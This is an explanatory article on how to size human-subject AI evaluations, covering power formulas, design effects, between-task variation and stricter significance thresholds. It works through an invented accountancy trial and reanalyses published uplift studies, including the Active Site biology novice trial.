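# Cost, statistical power and recruitment in human-subject AI evaluations

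## What these studies measure and how their size is calculated

A human-subject AI evaluation measures how people perform a task with an AI system, usually against a comparison condition. Researchers more commonly test AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model works through alone for a score. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a benchmark. A human-subject evaluation scores people's work, such as the bugs a programmer fixes, the contract a law student drafts or the laboratory plan a novice writes. Researchers therefore have to recruit participants, pay them and wait while they work. Participants also differ in skill and effort, so a study with only a handful of them provides little evidence.

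Most of these studies estimate uplift, the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes. Uplift can be zero or negative, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. The usual method is the randomized controlled trial (RCT), which randomly assigns participants to work with or without the AI system. A related method, the centaur evaluation, scores a human and an AI system solving a task together, and may compare one AI system with another instead of with no AI.

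### Why put people in the evaluation

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that machine learning researchers should make more use of centaur evaluations, which score a person and a model working together. Their premise is that developers tend to build towards whatever their field measures. On their account, scoring models alone steers developers towards models that replace people, and scoring the pair gives them a reason to build models that help. The paper also argues that qualities such as interpretability and helpfulness can be measured directly only when somebody uses the system, and that joint tasks can be harder and more realistic than existing tests. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, traces the habit of scoring models alone to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a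 human's.

The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses the idea as a production function, Y = f(K, L), where Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. The human's performance alone is f(0, L), and the AI system's is f(K, 0), which is what a benchmark measures. Human uplift is f(K, L) − f(0, L), and measuring either term requires human participants.

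The same page gives several reasons why such evaluations remain rare. Human studies cost money and take time, their results are harder to reproduce than an automated score, and many machine learning teams have little experience designing experiments. Researchers also lack a simulated human they trust enough to try out new tests cheaply. The page lists the group's own centaur evaluations as in preparation.

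Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, take a similar position and apply it to safety. They argue that a test of whether a model could help someone design a bioweapon is already a test of a human–AI team, and that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk. They also cite earlier work in which raising a model's solo accuracy could make the team less useful, because people struggled to predict when a complex model would be right. Both of these are position papers, and their claim that benchmarks push developers towards replacing workers rests mostly on economic reasoning about incentives. The narrower claim, that a solo score can mislead about the team's performance, is supported by studies and would by itself justify running some evaluations with people.

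Kulveit and colleagues would keep benchmarks for screening, use simulated users for quick iteration, and reserve real participants for systems close to deployment or for a first baseline in a new domain. They acknowledge that ethics approval, recruitment and coordination are far slower and more expensive than using a static dataset, and they hope that shared platforms and crowdsourced labour will spread the expense. They answer the objection that people vary too much for reproducible results by calling for better experimental design, including "appropriate sample sizes", which can be calculated.

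### A small invented trial

Suppose the head of training at an accountancy firm wants to know whether an AI assistant helps trainees find errors in a set of accounts. She recruits 40 trainees and randomly assigns 20 to each of two arms, the groups or conditions that a trial compares. One arm uses the assistant. The other is the control condition, against which she will judge the assistant. Trainees in this arm use their usual spreadsheet software and web search, with all AI features switched off. Uplift is always relative to the control condition. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described controls ranging from basic internet search to access to human experts, and the same assistant would probably look weaker against the experts.

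The outcome is the quantity the trial measures, here a mark out of 100 for the errors each trainee finds. Trainees with the assistant average 66 and the others 56, a difference of 10 points. Within each arm, the marks have a standard deviation (σ) of 20 points, which is roughly how far a trainee's mark typically differs from the arm's average. Dividing the difference by σ gives the standardized effect size, d = 0.5, which researchers can compare across trials with different marking scales.

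With a different forty trainees, the difference would not have been exactly 10. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically is from the true value. For two arms of n people each, it equals σ√(2/n), so here it is 20 × √(2/20), or 6.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and over many trials 95% of such intervals contain the true difference. Her interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the result is consistent both with the assistant doing slight harm and with it adding more than a full standard deviation.

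By convention, researchers declare an effect only if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, which is why the test is called two-sided. This rule sets the false positive rate, the probability of declaring an effect when none exists, at 5%. It is equivalent to requiring a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect. Her difference had to exceed 12.4 points to meet this rule, but it was 10 points, which gives a p-value of 0.11, so she cannot declare an effect.

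Her result does not show that the assistant is ineffective, because her trial had low statistical power, which is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. If the assistant adds 10 points, estimates from trials like this one scatter around 10 with a standard error of 6.3. Only about 35% of them exceed 12.4, so a trial of this size misses a real 10-point gain about two times in three.

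### The sample size formula

More participants shrink the standard error, and the number she needs follows from two requirements. The bar for declaring an effect stands 1.96 standard errors above zero. For 80% of estimates to clear it, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true difference, δ, must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, or 2.80 × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives

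n per arm = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where z₁ comes from the false positive rate (1.96 for 5% two-sided) and z₂ from the power (0.84 for 80%). The squared sum is 7.85. With σ = 20 and δ = 10, n is 2 × 400 × 7.85 / 100 = 62.8, so she needs 63 trainees per arm and 126 in all, about three times as many as she had. If the assistant adds only 4 points (d = 0.2), she needs 393 per arm, or 786 in all. Software that replaces the normal distribution with the slightly wider t distribution adds one more person to each arm.

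Because the formula squares δ, halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 252 trainees per arm, compared with 63 for a 10-point gain. The formula also squares σ, so if the planner can halve the spread of the marks, she needs only a quarter as many trainees.

These numbers are a problem for the centaur programme. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a first study that compares four ways of resolving real issues from open-source software: a human alone, AI alone, a human and AI working at the same time, and a human and AI working asynchronously. The AI-alone condition needs no participants. If each person works in only one condition, the other three need 189 people in total at d = 0.5 and 1,179 at d = 0.2, before correction for multiple comparisons. Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest having many people do a writing or coding task with different AI models and comparing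 the outcomes. Each model then needs its own arm, and the difference between two good assistants is probably smaller than the difference between having an assistant and having none.

The formula assumes two equal arms with the same spread, a single outcome, one analysis at the end, and participants whose results do not depend on one another. The last assumption fails if trainees share tips. The formula also requires a value for σ, which nobody knows beforehand. If the marks in the real trial have a standard deviation of 25 points instead of 20, 126 trainees give 61% power, not 80%. The value of σ also combines differences between people, differences between tasks and noise, which need different remedies. The planner has to choose δ, and the sensible choice is the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision. If she enters the difference she hopes for instead, the trial will be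 cheaper but will probably miss anything smaller.

### How large the studies are in practice

Between July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The interviews covered 16 studies. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Six studies dealt with biology and biological risk, the most common subject. Others dealt with software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences. Seven looked in some way at whether a model could help an attacker cause worst-case harm.

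Fifteen of the studies were RCTs with at least two arms, one with access to a language model and one without. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000. The median was 110 participants, and three studies had more than 1,000. Most teams recruited whomever they could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches.

By the formula, a trial that splits 110 participants evenly between two arms, with 55 in each, has 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.53 or more. Its power is 35% for d = 0.3 and 18% for d = 0.2. These figures are only a rough guide, because a study with more than two arms has fewer people in each, while one that gives each participant several tasks may get more information from them. The sample of studies is also small and skewed, because the interviewers approached 53 experts, found many of them through one another,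 and spoke to only one person at an AI company. Still, a typical study of this kind could easily miss a modest effect. This matters most for the seven misuse studies, where a reader may take "no significant uplift" to mean that a model is safe.

A team cannot easily make up for a small study by repeating it on the next model. "It's not a static benchmark that you can just rerun," one interviewee said, since each repetition needs new participants.

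### A stricter threshold for new claims

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines from a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, recommends that new causal claims about the effects of AI meet a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05. Its reasons are that the field is young and early results set precedents, that researchers make many choices in the analysis, any of which can turn noise into a finding, and that companies and governments may act on what researchers publish. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for trials that have more than 1,000 people per group and are preregistered, meaning that the investigators filed the analysis plan in advance.

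Lowering the two-sided significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 raises z₁ from 1.96 to 2.81 and the squared sum in the formula from 7.85 to 13.3. The required sample therefore grows by 70% at the same 80% power.

| True effect (d) | Per arm at p < 0.05 | Per arm at p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 666 |

The guidelines also tell planners without better information to assume an effect of d = 0.3 to 0.4. Together the two rules imply a two-arm trial of 334 to 592 people, roughly three to five times the median sample size that Paskov and colleagues found.

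A stricter significance threshold requires more participants, and how much it reduces false discoveries depends on how often researchers test effects that are real. Suppose 100 of 1,100 tested claims are true, the ratio of one to ten that earlier advocates of the 0.005 threshold assumed for psychology. At 80% power and p < 0.05, researchers correctly detect 80 of the true effects and wrongly declare 50 of the false ones, so 38% of their announced discoveries are wrong. At p < 0.005 with the same power, the false discoveries fall from 50 to 5, and their share falls to 6%. But if half of all tested claims are true, the share is already 6% at the ordinary 5% threshold. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, object that nobody has the data to estimate this ratio properly. The pessimistic ratio of one to ten looks doubtful for AI assistance, since a tool that changes how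 people work will seldom have no effect at all. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) also criticizes the calculation for using one value for power, although power changes with the size of the effect.

Advocates also cite replications in psychology, where 49% of original findings with p below 0.005 held up when other teams repeated the study, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens and colleagues suspect that part of the gap is due to p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until the p-value passes the threshold. A stricter threshold gives limited protection against p-hacking. *Why "Redefining Statistical Significance" Will Not Improve Reproducibility* (2017) presents a model in which more than 20% of positive findings are still false at 0.005, even with a fairly low level of p-hacking. Preregistration, which the 2026 guidelines also require, addresses p-hacking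 more directly.

Lakens and colleagues expect that larger samples would also lead a field with fixed resources to run fewer replications and rely more on people who are easy to recruit. Both are already weak points of uplift research. *The world of research has gone berserk* (2018) simulated a scientific community that adopted the 0.005 threshold together with a minimum sample size. Published findings became 30% more reliable, but breakthrough discoveries fell by 85%. Some of the increase in sample size is avoidable. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) calculated that a design that lets researchers stop early could meet the 0.005 threshold with about as many participants, on average, as a conventional trial at 0.05.

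If a team cannot recruit more people, the stricter threshold reduces its study's power. With 55 participants per arm and a true effect of d = 0.3, power falls from 35% to 11%. That may be acceptable for a vendor who wants to announce that a product makes workers faster, because a false claim could mislead many buyers. In a trial of whether a model helps novices towards a biological weapon, a missed effect can do more harm than a false alarm, and the stricter threshold makes misses more common. Lakens and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the threshold for each study by weighing the two errors, and defend the choice before they collect data. This approach suits such a varied field better than a single threshold for every new claim. The guidelines also call for reporting the exact p-value with an effect size and a confidence interval, which requires no extra participants.

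## How differences between participants and tasks set the sample size

In the accountancy trial, the marks had a standard deviation σ of 20 points. A planner who wants a smaller standard error has to know what makes up that spread, because recruiting more trainees averages out the differences between trainees but not the differences between sets of accounts. Those average out only if the trial uses more sets of accounts.

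### The parts of a result

Suppose each trainee now checks several sets of accounts. A standard model writes the mark of trainee i on set j as

y = μ + Sᵢ + Dⱼ + x(δ + Gᵢ + Hⱼ) + e

where μ is the overall average and x is +½ for a trainee with the assistant and −½ for one without. The other terms are:

- Sᵢ, the trainee's skill, meaning how far her marks lie above or below the average across all the accounts.
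- Dⱼ, the difficulty of the set, which raises or lowers everybody's mark on it.
- δ, the average uplift, which is what the trial estimates.
- Gᵢ, how much more or less than average the assistant helps this trainee. Someone who accepts every suggestion unread may have a negative G.
- Hⱼ, how much more or less than average it helps on this set. An assistant that misreads scanned invoices will have a low H wherever the accounts contain many of them.
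- e, the leftover noise from slips, lucky guesses and uneven marking.

The uplift for one trainee on one set is therefore δ + Gᵢ + Hⱼ. Every term except μ and δ has a mean of zero and its own variance. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the full model, which has extra terms for effects specific to particular person–task pairs. These terms merge into e when each person does each task once. The paper codes the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes its gain terms half the size of G and H here, so anyone who uses its formulas has to halve the standard deviations of G and H first.

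A trial with one mark per trainee cannot separate these parts, because the same 20 marks reflect skill, personal gain and noise together. A pilot in which a few people each do several tasks can at least separate stable differences between people from noise. Separating personal gain (Gᵢ) from skill (Sᵢ) requires participants who have worked both with and without the assistant.

### Why extra tasks cannot replace people

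When recruiting is hard, researchers can give each participant more tasks instead of finding more people. In a between-subject design, where each participant works in only one condition, adding tasks increases statistical power at first, but further tasks bring almost no improvement.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of outcome variance that comes from stable differences between participants. If ρ is 0.4, then 160 of the 400 units of variance in the trainees' marks are stable and 240 are noise. Averaging a trainee's marks over m sets of accounts divides the noise by m but leaves the stable part alone, so the average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). That is larger than the variance of m independent marks, σ²/m, by a factor known as the design effect:

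design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 30 trainees each check 20 sets of accounts, they produce 600 marks. With an intraclass correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6, so these marks carry about as much information as 70 independent ones. Doubling the work to 40 sets each raises this only to 72, and the limit is 30/0.4 = 75 however many sets they check. Sixty trainees checking 10 sets each would also produce 600 marks, but these would carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Adding trainees helps more because chance may put the stronger trainees in one arm, and having the same trainees check more sets does not correct that imbalance.

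With 15 trainees per arm, the trial has 80% power to detect a difference of about 13 points. An analyst who treats the 600 marks as coming from 600 separate people will think it can detect a difference of 5 points. Her standard error will also be too small by a factor of 2.9, so if the assistant has no effect, she will still declare one about half the time, instead of 5% of the time.

Detecting the 10-point gain required 63 trainees per arm when each had one mark. With five sets per trainee, it requires 33 per arm, and with twenty sets, 27. No number of sets lowers the requirement below 26. These figures assume that any two marks from the same trainee are equally correlated, which is false if trainees learn or tire as they go.

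The best number of tasks per participant depends on what each participant costs to recruit. *Power contours* (2019), which has an online tool for this kind of trade-off, expresses the cost of recruiting one person as a number of trials, c. It then searches for the number of people, N, and trials per person, k, that give 80% power at the lowest total cost, N(k + c). In the simple between-subject case, the cheapest number of trials per person is k = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). If recruiting and briefing a trainee costs as much as ten sets of accounts, then at ρ = 0.4 the cheapest plan is about four sets each. It needs 70 trainees and costs the equivalent of 980 sets, compared with 1,620 for the plan with twenty sets each. Simulations in *How Many Participants?*, which drew on reaction times from more than 400 people, likewise generally showed higher power when a fixed total number of trials was divided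 among more people.

### How a short task list limits power

The calculation so far assumes that the assistant helps equally on every set of accounts. Suppose instead that its effect varies between tasks with standard deviation τ, the spread of Hⱼ. If everyone does the same m tasks, the average effect on those tasks will typically differ from the average over all such tasks by τ/√m. This error is the same for every participant, so recruiting cannot reduce it. For N people in two equal arms, the squared standard error of the estimated uplift is

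SE² = (4σ²/N)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) + τ²/m

and only the part with N in it shrinks as people join.

If an evaluation has 10 tasks, a mean effect of 0.2 and a between-task standard deviation τ of 0.3, both measured in standard deviations of a single result, the standard error is 0.3/√10 = 0.095 even with unlimited participants. The true effect is then 2.11 standard errors from zero, only 0.15 above the 1.96 needed for statistical significance, so power cannot exceed about 56%. The ceiling falls to about 47% when the appropriate t distribution replaces the normal, because ten tasks give a poor estimate of how much the effect varies.

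Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, showed that this ceiling is typical of experiments in which everyone responds to the same items, and that it can be low. Using the formula above with ρ = 0.4, power for the example is:

| People in total | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| 300 | 37% | 51% | 62% |
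| 1,000 | 48% | 72% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 56% | 85% | 99% |

Adding tasks barely raises statistical power in a study with 100 participants, because there are too few participants. With 1,000 participants, going from 10 tasks to 20 raises power more than recruiting any number of additional people.

Few participants will complete 40 tasks, but a trial can cover that many by splitting people into blocks that each get different tasks, as Judd and colleagues recommend. If 300 people are in four blocks, and each block works through its own 10 tasks in both arms, power rises from 37% to 59%. Participants do no extra work, but someone has to write and mark the additional tasks.

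The ceiling on power is even lower if each task appears in only one condition, because the AI arm may get the easier tasks. For an effect of d = 0.5, Judd and colleagues' formula for this design implies a ceiling of roughly 25% with eight tasks if differences between tasks make up 30% of the variance. With 32 tasks and a 10% share, the ceiling is above 99%.

If researchers leave task variation out of the analysis, the ceiling disappears from their calculations, but they are then testing only whether AI helped on the particular tasks in the study. This is sometimes the right question, for example when a misuse trial tests every step of one fixed laboratory protocol. More often, the tasks stand for a wider kind of work. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that researchers should model tasks as a source of random variation whenever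 they could just as well have picked others, even if they didn't draw the tasks at random.

Ignoring variation between tasks produces false positives, and recruiting more people makes them more common. If τ is still 0.3 with 10 tasks, but the average effect over all such tasks is zero, an analysis that ignores task variation gives a false positive 11% of the time with 100 people and 42% of the time with 1,000. This happens because the average effect over the ten chosen tasks is nearly always slightly different from zero, and a large enough trial will detect that difference.

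*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which 1,621 people, some with AI advice, worked on two sentiment-classification tasks and one set of logic questions. The original analysis found that people with AI advice beat both people alone and the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the finding held for the two classification tasks but not for the logic questions, even though the dataset contained 65,840 answers.

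### When people work in groups

Results from people who discuss a problem together are not independent. If the outcome belongs to the group, such as a joint decision, the sample size is the number of groups. If a trial assigns whole teams to AI or no AI but scores each member, the design effect applies, with m as the team size. At a correlation of 0.4 within teams, teams of ten have a design effect of 4.6.

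*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three as they discussed how to divide real donations among charities. Each group had three five-minute rounds of discussion, each under a different condition. The first study compared three language models as facilitators, and the second compared two facilitation styles against having no facilitator. The main outcome was how much closer the members' preferred allocations became through discussion, which gives one score per group per round.

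Since each group supplied its own comparison, they calculated the number of groups as G = (z₁ + z₂)²/d², where d is the mean difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across groups. They also tightened the significance threshold to allow for several comparisons, to 0.05/3 in the first study and 0.05/2 in the second. Their formula gives the following requirements, and the last row gives the power of the groups that finished:

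| | Comparing models | Comparing styles |
|---|---|---|
| Planned effect (d) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Groups needed | 86 | 264 |
| People needed | 258 | 792 |
| People recruited | 258 | 796 |
| Groups that finished | 68 | 225 |
| Power for the planned effect | 69% | 73% |

The second study was designed to detect an effect a little over half as large, so it needed three times as many people. Both studies ended below the planned 80% power because Parisi and colleagues discarded a group's data if any member left. With groups of three, 7% of individuals dropping out independently would eliminate a fifth of the groups.

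Neither study found a significant effect on agreement. Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator, but Parisi and colleagues tested this using individual answers, as if people who had just shared a conversation were independent. They also counted the groups in which at least two of the three members preferred the same condition, and found a similar pattern. This check is worth using in any group study that reports individual opinions.

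### How much people and tasks vary in practice

Few AI evaluations report their variance components, so planners often have to guess ρ and τ. The available studies suggest that the benefit of AI varies considerably from person to person.

Riedl and Weidmann provide the most direct estimates. They used data from 667 people who answered three multiple-choice questions alone and then nine with one of two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The questions came from a pool of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Their statistical model estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and accounts for the difficulty of each question. It predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one ability per person.

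People's ability alone and their ability with AI had a correlation of only 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. AI narrowed the differences in ability between people, from a variance of 1.39 on the log-odds scale to 0.58. The gain from AI therefore had a variance across people of 1.39 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.34 × √(1.39 × 0.58), or about 1.36, so people differed nearly as much in how much AI helped them as in how well they did without it.

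Three solo questions give only a rough measure of one person's ability. Among people who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64, which would reduce the variance of the gain to about 0.8 if the other figures stayed the same. Multiple-choice questions also leave the strongest people little room to improve, which exaggerates the narrowing. Still, a planner should not borrow a default from laboratory psychology. In the worked example in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, differences between people in the size of the effect account for less than 0.1% of the variance.

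The same estimates give a rough value for ρ. On the log-odds scale, the noise in a right-or-wrong answer has a variance of about 3.29, so ρ is 1.39/(1.39 + 3.29) = 0.30 for people alone and 0.15 for people with AI. With 20 questions each, the design effects would be 6.6 and 3.8. Riedl and Weidmann also tested whether the relationship between a question's difficulty and a person's gain varied from person to person, and found no sign that it did. This supports using separate terms for people and tasks, at least for questions of this kind.

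Evidence from real software work is less precise. In late 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a second study of developers, which randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an overall speedup of 6%. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%.

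These figures suggest that both G and H matter, but they are weak evidence for any particular value. TFD gives no measure of uncertainty and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference between tasks larger. The 25% is also the highest of many noisy estimates, which tends to make it too high. The model reduces this bias by pulling each developer's estimate towards the average, but does not remove it.

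A very large sample can still give an imprecise answer. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in all. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26.08% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The combined experiments had 80% power only for an increase of 29% or more (2.80 times the standard error). The p-value is about 0.011, above the stricter 0.005 threshold.

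In *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Cui et al., 2024), developers' output varied greatly from week to week, and less experienced developers gained more from the AI tool, partly because more of them took it up. The companies tracked developers for up to fourteen months. Tracking developers for more weeks averages out each person's good and bad weeks, but not the lasting differences between developers.

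*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 computer science students and recent graduates. Each did four programming tasks, two with an AI coding agent and two without, so the study could compare each person's results with and without AI. Participants passed 28 of 90 tasks with AI (31.1%) and 17 of 90 without (18.9%), a difference of 12.2 percentage points (p = 0.007).

If the 180 results had come from 180 different people, the study would have had 80% power only for a difference of about 18 points or more. The reported p-value matches a sign test in which 13 pairs favour AI, 2 favour working without it and the rest are tied. Because so few pairs disagree, pairing lowers the detectable difference to about 12 points, almost exactly what the study found. The study would probably have missed a true gain of 6 points, since its power to detect one was below one in three.

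Luo and colleagues report confidence intervals of 12.1% to 28.2% for the pass rate without AI and 22.5% to 41.3% for the pass rate with it. These match the standard formula for 90 independent results, but each person contributed two results to each rate. If the correlation between a person's two results is ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.3 and the intervals should be about 14% wider.

The study sampled tasks better than it sampled people, because it drew on 45 task templates. But Luo and colleagues kept a template only if the AI models they tested almost always failed it on their own, and they added tedious work to make unaided solutions slow. The 12 points therefore estimate δ for tasks of that kind, and the average for more ordinary programming work could be quite different.

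## Why the effect is often harder to detect than planned

Many safety evaluations record a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a novice can complete a laboratory procedure, rather than a score out of 100. The planner then needs no separate value for σ, because the success rate p fixes the standard deviation at √(p(1 − p)). But she has to guess, often with little evidence, what share of participants will succeed without AI. She also has to guess what share of each arm will actually use AI. If either guess is wrong, even a carefully run trial can have far less statistical power than intended.

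### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates. Active Site, a research nonprofit that studies what AI contributes to biology, ran the trial between June and August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

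Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The AI group received new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 on 7 August, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

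The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. They used low-risk materials to represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received objectives but no protocols, worked without human guidance and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

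The preregistered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI achieved this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference between the full arms was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059).

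### Why 75 people per arm were too few

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A one-sided test looks only for uplift, so the estimate has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero instead of 1.96. In exchange, the researchers give up the possibility of declaring that AI made people worse. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the usual normal approximation is

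n per arm = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.28. The first square root reflects the spread of results if AI has no effect, which determines the bar for significance. The second reflects the spread if the planned effect is real.

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. The numerator is then (1.062 + 0.804)² = 3.48. Dividing by 0.216², the square of the difference between the two rates, gives 74.6, which rounds up to 75 people per arm. They aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

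They had calculated the 18.8% from assumed success rates for each task, which in the control arm were 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. They also assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production, because a person who can do one is more likely to manage the other. The chance of passing both is 0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) = 0.321, and multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives 0.188. The next table compares these assumptions with the results, using the success rates by task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

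| | Planned, without AI | Planned, with AI | Observed, without AI | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The assumption for cell culture without AI was close to the observed result. The other two tasks were far harder than the pilot work had suggested, and the models often gave wrong answers on cloning, where the planned effect of AI was largest.

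In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The same formula shows what each set of rates requires:

| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | People per arm for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (plan) | 40.4% | 75 |
| 12% (forecast) | 27% | 118 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 13.2%, a doubling | 349 |
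| 6.6% (observed) | 8.7%, a rise of a third | about 2,700 |

AI roughly doubles the completion rate in the plan, the forecast and the third row, but the required sample more than quadruples across the three. When success is rare, halving the success rate roughly doubles the number of people needed to detect a given ratio. If only 3.3% of the control arm had finished, detecting a doubling would have taken 738 people per arm.

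With about 76 people per arm, the trial would still have had 76% power if the forecasters had been right. At the control arm's actual completion rate, it had 90% power only if AI raised completion to about 23%, or 3.5 times the control rate.

Hong and colleagues express their power calculation in odds ratios, where the odds of success are p/(1 − p). From a base of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rise to 12.3%, and an odds ratio of 3 means a rise to 17.4%. They report 36% power to detect the smaller effect and 73% to detect the larger. Both figures may be slightly too high. The formula above gives 33% and 66%, and these fall to roughly 24% and 57% with Fisher's exact test, a more cautious test that works directly from the counts. They switched to it because so few people had succeeded. The AI arm had four successes, but it needed 13 to differ significantly from the control arm's five.

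Active Site explains that, with so few successes, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more finishers in the AI arm would have put it ahead. If success at the three tasks had been independent, only about 1% of the control arm would have completed all of them, but 6.6% did. Part of this gap arose because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. The rest suggests that a few capable people, assigned to arms by chance, accounted for most of the successes.

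Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science too, so a planner's own guess is likely to be optimistic. They suggest larger pilots or longer studies. Even a small pilot of the control condition can help if it runs for the full length of the study. Suppose 20 people had attempted all the tasks without AI. At a true completion rate of 6.6%, there would have been a 62% chance that at most one of them finished. At the planned rate of 18.8%, the chance would have been only 9%, so seeing one or no completions would have been a clear warning that the planned rate was too high.

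### What partial progress added

The primary outcome treats someone who failed at the last step of the last task the same as someone who never began. Hong and colleagues recovered some of the lost information by looking at how far people got.

The researchers had preregistered a milestone for each task, an easier standard than full success. More people in the AI arm reached the milestone in every task except virus production. But the milestones came late in each task and did little to distinguish people who had made real progress from those who had made almost none. So the researchers divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and recorded who completed each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. (Active Site's account lists 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead at 16.) People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02).

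A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons. The same people appear at every step, and nobody reaches a later step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. To allow for this, Hong and colleagues treated the furthest step each person reached as a single outcome and compared the arms task by task. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. These results are encouraging but, for most purposes, not conclusive.

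They also combined the pass-or-fail results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior (a rough statement of which values are plausible) and updates it with the data. The model included a skill level for each participant and a separate effect of AI for each task, and it pulled the task effects towards their average. With this partial pooling, data from a task with many successes, such as cell culture, help estimate the effect for a task with few.

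The results are risk ratios, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, meaning that, under the model, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range. For a typical task of this kind, including ones not in the trial, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability under the model that AI helps. The estimate of 1.42 is easy to mistake for uplift in completing the whole sequence, which was estimated at 1.32. It also depends more on the prior than it would with fifty tasks, because the variation in AI's effect between tasks was estimated from only five.

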